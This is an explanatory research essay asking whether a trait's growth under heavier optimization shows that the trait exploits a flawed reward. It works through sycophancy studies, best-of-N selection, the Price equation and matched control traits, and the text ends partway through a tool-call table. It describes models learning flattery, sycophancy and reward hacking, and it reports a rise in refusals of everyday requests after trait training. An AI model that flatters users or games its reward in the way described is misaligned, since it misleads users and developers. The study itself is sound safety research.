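# Intended traits also grow with optimization: what a dose-response test for reward exploitation can show

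## The dose-response test and the objection to it

Researchers use a dose-response test to infer why a language model changes under optimization from how it changes. They optimize the model increasingly hard against a reward and count how often a trait such as flattery appears in its responses at each level. If the count rises, they conclude that the trait exploits a flaw in the reward. The test needs little beyond saved copies of the model from different points in training. Its conclusion often looks right for flattery, but it gives the same result for traits the developer wanted, such as correct answers, which also become more common with optimization.

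### Training on a proxy reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, some procedure scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality of the response, which the developer can't measure directly. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a reward model that is nearly perfect by the standard of present tools at best correlates with how the chatbot performs in use.

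The scores can come from people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model or preference model, learns to predict their choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model. If r is the learned reward, the probability that people prefer response A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers can also get scores from users of a finished product, for instance through thumbs-up ratings. For code and mathematics, an automatic check such as unit tests or a proof checker can supply the score.

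Developers usually add a brake, so that the model does not drift too far from the one they started with. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training then maximizes

average proxy reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model.

KL divergence measures how far optimization has moved the distribution of responses from that of the starting model. It is the average, over responses written by the optimized model, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under that model and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the distribution hasn't changed. β sets the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, so a larger β means harder optimization.

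Best-of-N selection does something similar without any training. For each prompt, a researcher draws N responses from the starting model, scores them with the proxy reward, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't change, but the responses that reach the user come from the upper end of the reward scale, and they move further up as N grows. Researchers like the method because it is simple to run and lets them vary N while keeping everything else fixed.

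### Measuring the dose

The optimization dose is how hard someone has optimized the proxy reward. Researchers report it as training steps, the reward weight β, N, or KL divergence, and no general rule converts one into another.

Two models at the same KL divergence have not had the same dose in any useful sense if one was optimized by best-of-N and the other by reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains why. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so it depends only on N. It grows slowly, from about 2.5 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for 32 responses to about 6 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also produced far more divergence than best-of-N for a comparable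 change in reward.

Another defect of KL divergence as a measure is that it counts every change. A model that learned to write "do not" wherever it used to write "don't" would have a much higher KL divergence, though perhaps no reward model would score it differently. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure, and the two methods look much more alike on that scale. However, proxy scores are hard to compare between reward models because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

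In practice, a curve of trait against dose can be interpreted only if every point on it comes from the same optimization method, starting model and reward. For example, we don't know whether a full reinforcement learning run is a larger or smaller dose than best-of-N sampling with N = 32, or by how much.

### The test as an argument

Written out, the test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Exploits become more common as the optimization dose rises.
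2. This trait becomes more common as the optimization dose rises.
3. Therefore this trait is an exploit.

There is good reason to believe that exploits grow with optimization. If a reward has a flaw, responses that benefit from the flaw score higher than they should, and optimization makes high-scoring responses more common regardless of how they earned their scores. The inference from growth to exploitation also appears in current research. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of truth, increases significantly during RLHF, and in the same sentence attributes the increase to the model learning to exploit the reward model's sensitivity to agreement.

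The term "dose-response" comes from medicine. Calabrese (2016), in *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine*, traces the idea to nineteenth-century work on disinfectants, including experiments in 1881 in which Robert Koch dried anthrax spores on silk threads and timed how long they survived in various solutions. Epidemiologists later took a rising curve as a sign of causation. Hill (1965), in *The environment and disease*, listed such a gradient among nine considerations for telling causes from mere associations. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, quote Hill's example that deaths from lung cancer rise linearly with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Hill thought this added a great deal to the simpler evidence that smokers die of it more often.

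Epidemiologists have since become warier. Shimonovich and colleagues conclude that a gradient may be worth less than people commonly think, because it can easily arise from confounding, where another factor varies along with the exposure. Rothman and Greenland (2005) give an example in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. Down syndrome becomes more common with birth order, but only because mothers of later children are older on average and the risk rises with the mother's age.

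Language models differ from the birth-rank example because the experimenter chooses N, while nobody assigns birth ranks. A clean best-of-N experiment therefore leaves little doubt that selection on the reward caused the trait to grow, but it does not settle why responses with the trait scored well. The trait may occur alongside another feature of the response that earned the score, and that feature would be the counterpart of the mother's age.

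A gradient can still separate two explanations if they predict different curves. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute over estrogen therapy and cancer of the uterine lining. If estrogen caused the cancer, risk should rise with longer use. If it only caused bleeding that led doctors to find existing cancers, the excess in diagnoses should be greatest among women who had just started. Long-term users showed the same association as short-term users, which ruled out early detection as the explanation for all but a small fraction of cases.

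### Sycophancy as the test case

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of rising curves in this field. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tracked three forms of sycophancy against the dose of optimization. Feedback sycophancy is how much more favorably a model comments on a text when the user claims to like it than when they claim to dislike it. Answer sycophancy is how much a user's hint at an answer changes the model's accuracy on factual questions. Mimicry sycophancy is how often a model analyzing a famous poem repeats the user's wrong attribution without correcting it.

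The researchers first ran best-of-N sampling on a version of Claude 1.3, doubling N from 1 to 32 and picking the best response with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They then measured the same traits throughout Claude 2's reinforcement learning. An appendix repeats the measurement on a separate run, in which a 52-billion-parameter model learned from a different preference model. In that run, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

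Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, studied feedback sycophancy with openly available models. They had the chat model OpenChat-3.5 comment on poems and measured how much more positive its comments were when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. As N rose to 32, this gap widened against the reward model UltraRM but clearly narrowed against another, Starling-RM. Yet Starling-LM, which is OpenChat-3.5 after reinforcement learning on Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5.

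| Reward and method | Feedback | Answer | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 preference model, best-of-N | rose | fell | fell |
| Claude 2 preference model, reinforcement learning | rose | no rise reported | rose |
| 52-billion-parameter preference model, reinforcement learning | rose | rose | no clear trend |
| UltraRM, best-of-N | rose | not measured | not measured |
| Starling-RM, best-of-N | fell | not measured | not measured |
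| Starling-RM, reinforcement learning | rose slightly | not measured | not measured |

Applying the test mechanically to this table would give strange results. Mimicry would count as exploiting the Claude 2 preference model under reinforcement learning but not under best-of-N. Whether feedback sycophancy counted as exploiting Starling-RM would also depend on the method. Yet an exploit is supposed to depend on the reward and the trait, and the reward is the same under both methods. Some of this may be noise or mismatch. The two Claude 2 experiments began from different models and used different prompts. The Starling comparison rests on 100 poems and a small difference, and in a small check, the judge, GPT-4, changed its judgment on 17.5% of comparisons when the two comments swapped places (the final measurements average over both orders). Still, Sharma and colleagues note that the effects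 depend on the details of the optimization, and Shapira and colleagues complain that this kind of evidence leaves it unclear whether the growth comes from the learned reward, the algorithm or both together.

A falling curve is not decisive either, because a bad trait can decline overall even when the reward favors it in many individual cases. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with a misconception to replies that corrected it. The Claude 2 preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored such a reply above a correction with an explanation almost half the time. They then used this preference model to select the best of up to 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and sycophancy went down, but much less than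 it could have. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when they selected with an ideal scorer that always favored the truth.

Besides the dose-response curves, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 human comparisons and found that, other things equal, people more often preferred the response that matched the user's views. This was consistently among the strongest predictors of preference, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. They concluded only that the preference model sometimes favors sycophantic responses over truthful ones.

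Even the observation that sycophancy grows with the dose depends a good deal on which behavior one counts and how. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open models at successive stages of training. Every base model, one trained only to predict text, already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every model with further training, including those that had so far only learned to imitate example responses and had not yet been optimized on preferences. The paper also points out that the usual statistic, how often a model changes its answer, reflects both how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its original answer. A trained model can change its answers less often simply because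 it holds them more firmly.

### The objection

Even if the measurement is sound and the trait does grow, growth by itself doesn't show that the trait is an exploit, because intended traits grow too. A developer chooses a reward in the hope that good responses will score higher than bad ones. Where they do, optimization makes good traits more common, by the same mechanism and along the same kind of curve. For example, the human comparisons that favored agreement with the user also favored truthfulness, and no one would call truthfulness an exploit if it rose during training on them. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in a trait depends on how the trait covaries with the reward among the starting model's responses, and their expression has no term for real quality. Growth is therefore evidence of an exploit only to the extent that exploits grow more reliably than intended traits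 do.

A defender of the test might reply that sycophancy is plainly bad, so its growth under optimization must reflect a flaw somewhere. That seems reasonable, but the argument then rests mostly on the judgment that sycophancy is bad. The curve adds only that something in the training increases it. People disagree about whether longer answers, more caveats or a warmer tone are bad, and the curve cannot settle that disagreement.

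### Four sources of growth

A trait can grow with the dose for at least four reasons. Suppose a company trains a cooking assistant on its users' ratings.

The assistant starts mentioning the temperature at which chicken is safe to eat. Users' dinners turn out better, and they rate those responses higher. This is an intended trait because the developer wanted it and its proxy reward reflects real quality.

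The assistant also starts to praise whatever the user plans to cook. Users enjoy this and give higher ratings, but the food is no better. The praise is an exploit, a trait that earns more proxy reward than its real quality deserves. Calling it an exploit does not imply that the model intends to exploit anything or that the trait is worthless. A little encouragement may help a nervous cook and still raise the rating by more than that help justifies.

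Next, the model begins to write recipes in grams. Users rate exact quantities above vague ones, and the starting model mostly gave exact quantities in grams. The same recipe in ounces would have received the same rating. Grams are a hitchhiker trait, meaning one that spreads because it tends to occur in responses that score well for another reason. This case is the closest match to the example of birth rank and the mother's age.

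Finally, bad recipes get longer. Suppose the training algorithm spreads the penalty for a poor response evenly over its words. Each word of a long bad recipe then gets a smaller penalty than each word of a short one, so training discourages long bad recipes less than short ones. No user gave a higher rating for length. The growth is a side effect of the training algorithm and might vanish under a different one with the same ratings.

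Different causes need different remedies. The company should leave the safety advice alone, change how it collects or uses ratings to address the praise, and fix the algorithm to address the long failures. The use of grams may need no remedy unless its customers measure in ounces. A real trait often has several causes. Within a single training run, responses can get longer because users wanted more detail, because raters mistake length for effort, because thorough answers happen to be long, and because of how the algorithm distributes penalties. The average word count at each dose does not show how much each cause contributed.

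## What a rising curve measures

In an idealized form of training, the slope of a dose-response curve equals the covariance between the trait and the proxy reward. This covariance measures how much the two rise and fall together across the model's own responses.

### From rewards to frequencies

We consider a single prompt and assume that training can set the probability of each response freely. As before, training aims to maximize average proxy reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the starting model. π₀ is a response's probability under the starting model, π is its probability after optimization, and r is its proxy reward.

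Now move a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. Per unit of probability moved, average reward changes by r(A) − r(B), and the penalty changes by

(1/β) × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))].

If the gain in reward exceeded the extra penalty, it would pay to move more. If it fell short, it would pay to move some back. At the optimum, the two changes must therefore be equal for every pair of responses, and only one distribution has that property:

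π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z.

Here y is any response, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is the starting distribution with each response reweighted by the exponential of β times its reward. At β = 1, a one-point higher reward multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by about 2.7, and at β = 2 by about 7.4. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward.

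The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, draws a similar comparison in its behavioral selection model. In that model, a pattern in an AI's cognition spreads to the extent that it leads to behavior that gets the pattern selected, but the pattern's prior probability also matters.

To get from responses to traits, increase β slightly. Each response's weight, exp(βr), grows at the rate r, while Z grows at a rate equal to the current average reward. A response that scores above the average therefore gains probability and one that scores below it loses probability, in proportion to the distance from the average. Adding up these gains and losses over all the responses that show the trait gives

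change in the trait's frequency per unit of β = Cov(trait, r).

The trait counts as 1 where a response shows it and 0 where it doesn't. The covariance is the average of trait times reward, minus the average of the trait times the average of the reward. Both averages run over the responses the model writes at that dose, which may differ a lot from the ones it wrote at the start. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance splits into two factors:

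Cov(trait, r) = p(1 − p) × reward tilt,

where p is the trait's current frequency and the reward tilt is the average proxy reward of responses that show the trait minus the average for those that don't.

Shapira and colleagues calculate the total change from the starting model rather than the change over a small step. Their Theorem 1 gives the change in the trait's frequency as Cov(trait, exp(βr)) / Z, with the covariance taken over the starting model's responses. So a trait becomes more common than it was in the starting model exactly when its covariance with exp(βr) is positive. Their Theorem 2 covers small doses, where exp(βr) is nearly 1 + βr and the change is nearly β × Cov(trait, r). If this covariance, averaged over prompts, is positive, the trait is more common than at the start over some range of small doses, but the theorem doesn't establish what happens at larger ones.

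All of this holds separately for each prompt, because training moves probability between responses to the same prompt. A researcher who pools responses from different prompts can easily get the wrong sign. Suppose answers to an easy question score 2, answers to a hard one score 0, and admitting uncertainty adds 0.5 to either. The model admits uncertainty in 10% of its answers to the easy question and 60% of its answers to the hard one. When the answers are pooled, the uncertain ones average about 0.8 and the others about 1.4, so admitting uncertainty appears to lower the reward, even though optimization would make it more common on both questions.

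### Rare traits and near-universal ones

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the responses show the trait and shrinks toward zero at either end. When almost every response shows the trait, it has little room to grow, and when almost none does, there are few responses to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is barely amplified if a model's confidence in its knowledge is high regardless of the user's stance, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The growth formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the same factor.

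Percentages are therefore a poor way to compare how strongly the reward favors different traits. Suppose three traits start at 1%, 20% and 95%, each with a constant reward tilt of 1. By β = 3 they have reached 16.9%, 83.4% and 99.7%. The gains of 16, 63 and 5 percentage points could make it look as if the reward favors the middle trait far more than the others, though it favors all three equally. The odds, meaning the ratio of responses with the trait to responses without it, grew by the same factor for each trait, exp(3) or about 20. When the tilt is constant, the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line as β increases, and the slope of that line is the tilt.

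This correction applies to each prompt separately, but most published curves average over prompts. Suppose a model shows a trait in every response to half the prompts and in no response to the other half. Optimization can't change the trait's frequency, because no prompt has both kinds of response to choose between. But the average frequency is 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, so applying the correction to the average would wrongly predict the fastest growth.

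### Selecting the best of N

Best-of-N selection behaves much the same way, as the case N = 2 shows. Suppose 20% of the starting model's responses are flattering. Then 4% of candidate pairs contain two flattering responses, 64% contain none, and 32% are mixed. Selection can change the rate of flattery only through the mixed pairs. If the flattering response scores higher in 70% of them, flattery appears in 4% + 0.7 × 32% = 26.4% of the selected responses. If it scores higher in half, the rate stays at 20%. The share of mixed pairs is 2p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate of flattery, so the factor p(1 − p) appears again.

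For general N, Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues uses each response's rank. Let U be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. If there are no ties, the change in a trait's frequency is

N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1)),

with the covariance again taken over the starting model's responses. Raising U to a high power gives most of the weight to the very top of the reward scale. With N = 2, a response at the 99th percentile has only 1.1 times the weight of one at the 90th. With N = 32 it has about 19 times the weight. A large N therefore mostly reveals which traits appear among the few highest-scoring responses, and these need not be the traits that score well on average.

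The theorem describes best-of-N exactly, whereas the exponential formula describes the end point of an ideal training run. Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores, so stretching the reward scale doesn't change the selection. This is another reason a researcher can't convert N into β without knowing how the rewards are distributed.

### An equation for actual training steps

Most published curves come from checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning, and a checkpoint halfway through a run is not the optimum for some smaller β. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, approximates the exponential formula only near the end of a run, and only if the model is flexible enough.

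Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation that applies to any training step, whether or not the model is near an optimum. Let s be a response's trait score, which can be 0 or 1 or a matter of degree. Let ω be the response's probability after the step divided by its probability before the step. Then:

1. The average trait score after the step equals the average of ω × s over the responses from before the step, because multiplying by ω turns the old probabilities into the new ones.
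2. The average of ω over the old responses is 1, because the new probabilities must also add up to one.
3. Subtracting the old average of s leaves the average of ω × s minus the average of ω times the average of s, which is Cov(ω, s).

For example, suppose 20% of responses are flattering and a step multiplies the probability of each by 1.2. It must then multiply the probability of the others by 0.95 on average. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises from 20% to 24%.

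Sometimes the trait score of a given response changes as well. If Δs is that change, the full equation is

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs).

This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next under natural selection. The covariance is the selection term and the remainder is the transmission term. For traits that a reader can find in the text, such as sycophancy, the transmission term is zero because the same response has the same trait whichever checkpoint wrote it. The term can be nonzero when researchers measure a trait inside the network, for instance as activity along a direction in its internal representations, because training may rotate that direction. It is also nonzero if researchers change, partway through the run, the judge that scores the trait.

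The equation agrees with the earlier result when β rises by a small amount. In that case, ω is close to 1 plus the increase in β times how far the response's reward is above the average, so the selection term reduces to the covariance with r. In a real run, however, ω reflects everything the step did. The cooking assistant's long bad recipes would get a higher ω than its short ones even though no one rewarded length. A positive selection term is therefore weaker evidence about the reward than a positive covariance with the reward.

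Soubki and colleagues use a small simulation to illustrate how training can select for a trait without rewarding it. They built a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each and gave every response a hidden quality, which alone determined its probability of earning a reward. They also labeled some responses with a trait that had no influence on the reward but was either more common or less common among good responses. They then trained on the rewards for 2,000 steps with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward to those of other responses to the same prompt. The trait became more common when it was associated with high quality and less common when it was associated with low quality. If no response had the trait, its frequency could not change.

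The simulated reward had no flaw to exploit, since better responses were always more likely to earn it, but the trait still grew as optimization increased. A dose-response test would have misclassified the trait as an exploit.

Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues call such unselected traits "hitchhikers." Identifying one requires knowing what the reward targets, because a correlation between a trait and ω doesn't show whether the trait grew because it increased the reward or only alongside another trait that did.

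When Soubki and colleagues trained small language models on arithmetic and tracked sycophancy and internal features, the selection term also closely matched the measured changes. But they describe the equation as accounting that attributes changes between two existing checkpoints, not as a forecast. A researcher needs the later checkpoint to compute ω.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on December 3 with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines the causes of such changes more directly. Its Trait Selection Decomposition is a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures behind a trait's growth or decline, and the paper reports tests across several reinforcement learning setups and models. Apollo Research wants measurements that could help settle what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about training. It also wants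 developers to address the pressure that makes a misaligned trait more common, rather than the symptoms. A breakdown by pressure could, for example, separate a side effect of the algorithm from a preference in the reward. If the pressure does come from the reward, the developer still has to ask whether the trait should have been rewarded.

### Splitting the reward into quality and error

To pose that question in the same mathematics, split the proxy reward of each response into two parts:

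r = u + e,

where u is the response's real quality and e is the error, the amount by which the proxy reward overpays or underpays it. Covariances add, so the slope of the dose-response curve becomes

Cov(trait, r) = Cov(trait, u) + Cov(trait, e).

Optimization can increase a trait because the trait correlates with quality or because it correlates with errors in the reward. A rising curve measures only the combined effect, whereas a claim of exploitation is about the part due to error.

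For example, a model might sometimes check its answer before giving it and sometimes flatter the user. Checking adds 1 to both the proxy reward and real quality. Flattery also adds 1 to the proxy reward but subtracts 0.5 from real quality. Each trait initially appears in 20% of responses, independently of the other. At the start, the quality term for checking is 0.16 and the error term is 0. For flattery, they are −0.08 and 0.24, so the two terms sum to 0.16 for each trait.

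Each trait has a reward tilt of 1, so its odds start at 0.25 and grow by a factor of exp(β):

| Dose (β) | Responses that check | Responses that flatter | Average proxy reward | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 40.5% | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 64.9% | 64.9% | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 1.67 | 0.42 |

The two curves are identical at every dose, so more checkpoints or larger samples wouldn't help tell the traits apart. Changing the optimization method wouldn't help either. With best-of-N selection and random choice among ties, both traits reach 49% at N = 4, 74% at N = 16 and 96% at N = 64. Any procedure that responds only to the proxy reward must treat the traits alike, because swapping them leaves that reward unchanged.

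Average quality can also rise while the reward favors a bad trait. In the last column, it rises at every dose because the gain from checking is larger than the loss from flattery. If flattery had stayed at 20% while checking grew as before, quality at β = 3 would have been 0.73 instead of 0.42. In general, average quality rises with the dose as long as Cov(u, r) is positive. This covariance depends on the reward as a whole, so it can be positive even when the reward has a large error on a particular trait.

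The proxy reward can also be wrong about a trait that declines. Suppose made-up citations lower a response's real quality by 2.2 points but its proxy reward by only 0.2. Their frequency falls from 20% to 12% by β = 3, so a dose-response test would not detect a problem. If the reward had penalized them by the full 2.2 points, their frequency would have fallen to about 0.03%. The proxy reward's penalty is two points too small, which is a larger error than the one for flattery.

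The dose-response test would be valid if we already knew that a trait does nothing for real quality or harms it. Cov(trait, u) would then be zero or negative, so growth in the trait would imply that Cov(trait, e) is positive. The defender's earlier argument about sycophancy relies on the unstated premise that sycophancy does not improve real quality.

Even a positive error term doesn't quite establish that a trait is an exploit, because the trait may just be correlated with one. Suppose half of the flattering responses contain exclamation marks, compared with one in eight of the others, and the marks themselves affect neither proxy reward nor quality. The share of responses with exclamation marks also starts at 20%, and it reaches 44% by β = 3. The error term for the marks is positive, at 0.09, because they are more common in flattering responses. To call a trait an exploit, one needs to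 know what the trait itself adds to proxy reward and to quality when the rest of the response stays the same.

### What counts as error

Writing r = u + e assumes that proxy reward and real quality share a scale, but in practice the developer has no given conversion rate between them. The zero points don't matter, because adding a constant to every response leaves a covariance unchanged, but the units do. If one point of proxy reward corresponded to two points of quality as the judges score it, checking would merit only half a point of proxy reward and would count as over-rewarded. Flattery would count as over-rewarded at any conversion rate, since it lowers quality and still earns reward. The clearest cases of exploitation are therefore those where the proxy reward and the gold judgment move in opposite directions. Where a trait helps a little and earns a lot of reward, as encouragement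 might for a nervous cook, whether it counts as exploitation depends on how one matches the scales.

The split also lumps together different sources of error. A reward model may predict raters badly, or it may predict them well while the raters want something the developer doesn't. Shapira and colleagues focus on the raters. They prove that if the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices exactly, the reward tilt has the same sign as the average log-odds that people prefer a response with the trait to one without it. For example, flattery would have a tilt of 1 if people chose the flattering response about 73% of the time in every pair where only one response was flattering.

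The curve can slope downward under light optimization even when raters choose flattery in most comparisons, because its slope depends on the average log-odds. Suppose people prefer the flattering response 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is grotesque. Flattery wins about 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so light optimization would make it rarer.

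When an automatic checker favors bad responses, Shapira and colleagues regard this as a mistake in the specification, since a correct checker should tell good results from bad ones. In preference-based training, they see the same bias as a statistical effect of the feedback. On that view, a reward model that favors flattery may be working as designed, and a better reward model trained on the same comparisons would favor it too.

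### Where real training departs from the ideal

The exponential formula reweights every possible response, however rare, but real training can only reinforce responses the model produces. Suppose a trait appears in one of every million responses and has a reward tilt of 5. At β = 3, the formula predicts that its frequency will be about 77%. But a run that samples 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of producing the trait even once, and until that happens, the reward cannot reinforce it directly. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the more general point that exploration determines which behaviors the reward evaluates. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the model never produced the trait during training.

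The model samples common behaviors more often, so they get more chances to earn reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines such rich-get-richer dynamics in a simplified model of training, focusing on the model's starting point. A difference in growth between two traits may therefore be due as much to the starting model as to the reward, and converting percentages to odds won't fully remove it.

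Training also departs from the derivation because a language model computes every response's probability with the same weights. An update meant for one response therefore changes others, whereas the derivation let training set each probability separately. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how models trained on automatically checked tasks collapse onto a few strategies, includes this effect in its equations. In them, the change in a response's probability is a sum over the responses that training sampled, including responses to other prompts. Each sampled response contributes according to how much better than average it scored and how strongly the network links it to the response whose probability is changing.

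As a result, a trait can spread to prompts where the reward does not favor it. If a model learns that flattery is rewarded in comments on poems, it may start flattering programmers about their code, even if flattery has no effect on the reward for code reviews or slightly lowers it. Growth in flattery on code reviews would then not establish a reward tilt there, let alone an exploit. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights. Such spillover could be one reason mimicry of users' mistakes fell under best-of-N but rose under reinforcement learning in the Claude 2 experiments by Sharma and colleagues, though differences in prompts and starting models could also explain it.

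Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes unlimited comparison data and an exact optimum, and that departing from either assumption could change the predicted growth. I don't expect a real curve to follow the formulas closely at high doses.

Even in the ideal case, the reward tilt can change sign at high doses. As β grows, the weight exp(βr) increasingly favors the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring responses can outweigh a poor average. Suppose that among responses with some trait, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, while all responses without the trait score 0.5. The trait's average reward is 0.05, so the tilt starts at −0.45 and the trait begins to decline. If 20% of responses have the trait at the start, the share falls to 17.8% at β = 0.5, then rises to 27.3% at β = 1 and 95.3% at β = 2, when nearly all responses with the trait are ones that score 5. A researcher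 who measured the tilt on the starting model and stopped at β = 0.5 would have reported that the trait was declining and missed the later rise.

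## Run the same test on traits the developer wanted

A researcher who finds that flattery grew during training can judge how much that means by repeating the measurement on control traits, which are already known to be either intended traits or exploits. If correct answers and working code also became more common in the same run, growth is weak evidence that a trait is an exploit. The share of intended traits that grow is the test's false-positive rate, like the share of healthy people who test positive for a disease.

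### Choosing the controls

A control should match the suspect trait in its frequency in the starting model and its reward tilt, because these determine growth in the ideal case. Even if the reward scores all three traits correctly, flattery that starts at 20% with a tilt of 1 would look exceptional next to a control that starts at 95%, which has little room to grow. It would also look exceptional next to a control that starts at 20% with a tilt of 0.2, which reaches only 31% by β = 3, compared with 83% for flattery.

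One way to find matched controls is the following:

1. Draw about 32 responses from the starting model for each of a few hundred prompts, and score them with the proxy reward.
2. Mark each response for the suspect trait and for a long list of candidate controls, with the same kind of judge throughout.
3. Compute each trait's frequency and reward tilt within each prompt, then average the tilt over prompts, giving more weight to those where p(1 − p) is large.
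4. Keep the candidates closest to the suspect trait on both numbers, and fix the list before looking at any later checkpoint.

Adding controls mostly adds judging work. With 500 prompts, each checkpoint needs 16,000 responses with or without controls, but ten controls multiply the number of judgments by eleven. Finding traits whose status is really known is harder. Correct answers to questions with known solutions are a fairly safe choice. Admitting uncertainty is riskier, because a reward that favors it too strongly can teach the model to hedge on everything.

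A few traits with a tilt near zero are also worth including. They should stay flat, so if they rise, the researcher should suspect the judge, the training algorithm or spillover from other prompts. The researcher should suspect the same causes if flattery clearly grows more than its matched controls. That would mean the tilt in the starting model doesn't explain the growth, but it wouldn't make flattery an exploit.

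### Traits that developers trained on purpose

In June 2026, OpenAI published a large study of intended traits, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues listed fifteen traits they wanted, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and oversight). They had a language model write realistic conversations that test these traits in twelve domains, such as medicine, law and engineering, with grading criteria for each conversation. They then replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the result to a baseline trained on the standard mix alone with the same amount of compute.

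On new conversations covering seven of the traits, the model scored 0.607 on average, against 0.406 for the baseline. Its score was higher on every trait, by 0.14 to 0.24. The model also did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, which used different graders and formats. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and there was a statistically significant decline on three.

These headline figures compare two arms at the end of training, so they don't form a dose series. The arms also differ in what the reward targets as well as in how strongly training optimized for it. The paper plots many of the scores over the course of training, but the comparison between arms is stronger evidence that the trait rewards caused the gains. This is supported by a third arm, which used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not improve significantly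 on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved seven of them.

Intended traits can also spread to prompts where no one rewarded them. In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, but the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, including some about cheating on programming tasks. A researcher who measured honesty only on programming tasks would have seen it rise without any reward for it there.

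Refusals rose as well. The trained model refused 2.7% of representative everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the baseline, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2%. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that the everyday increase is much smaller. This is true in percentage points, but the odds of refusing grew by a factor of about 1.8 in everyday chat and about 2.1 in the evaluations. The comparison is rough because these are averages over different prompts, but the shift toward refusing may be similar in both settings and less visible where refusals are rare.

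It isn't obvious what kind of trait refusal is here. Some refusals are appropriate responses to dangerous requests, others may be an easy way to satisfy a grader, and others may be a side effect of general caution. The trained model also scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison covered only prompts that both models answered, so refusals don't explain most of the improvement. But a dose-response test wouldn't distinguish refusal from truthfulness, because both went up.

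### Tool calls in K2-Horizon

A curve over training steps is closer to how people use the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives such curves for the largest model. Its developers trained separate copies for different kinds of work and tracked how often a copy's attempt at a task contained an invalid tool call, meaning one that the software couldn't parse or that named a tool that didn't exist. Avoiding such calls is clearly an intended trait, and the reward penalized them.

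| Copy trained for | Attempts with an invalid call, start | End | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 32.2% | 0.10% | almost all within 30 steps |
| Search | 28.6% | 0.73% | almost all within 20 steps |
| Tool use | close to zero | close to zero | no room to improve |

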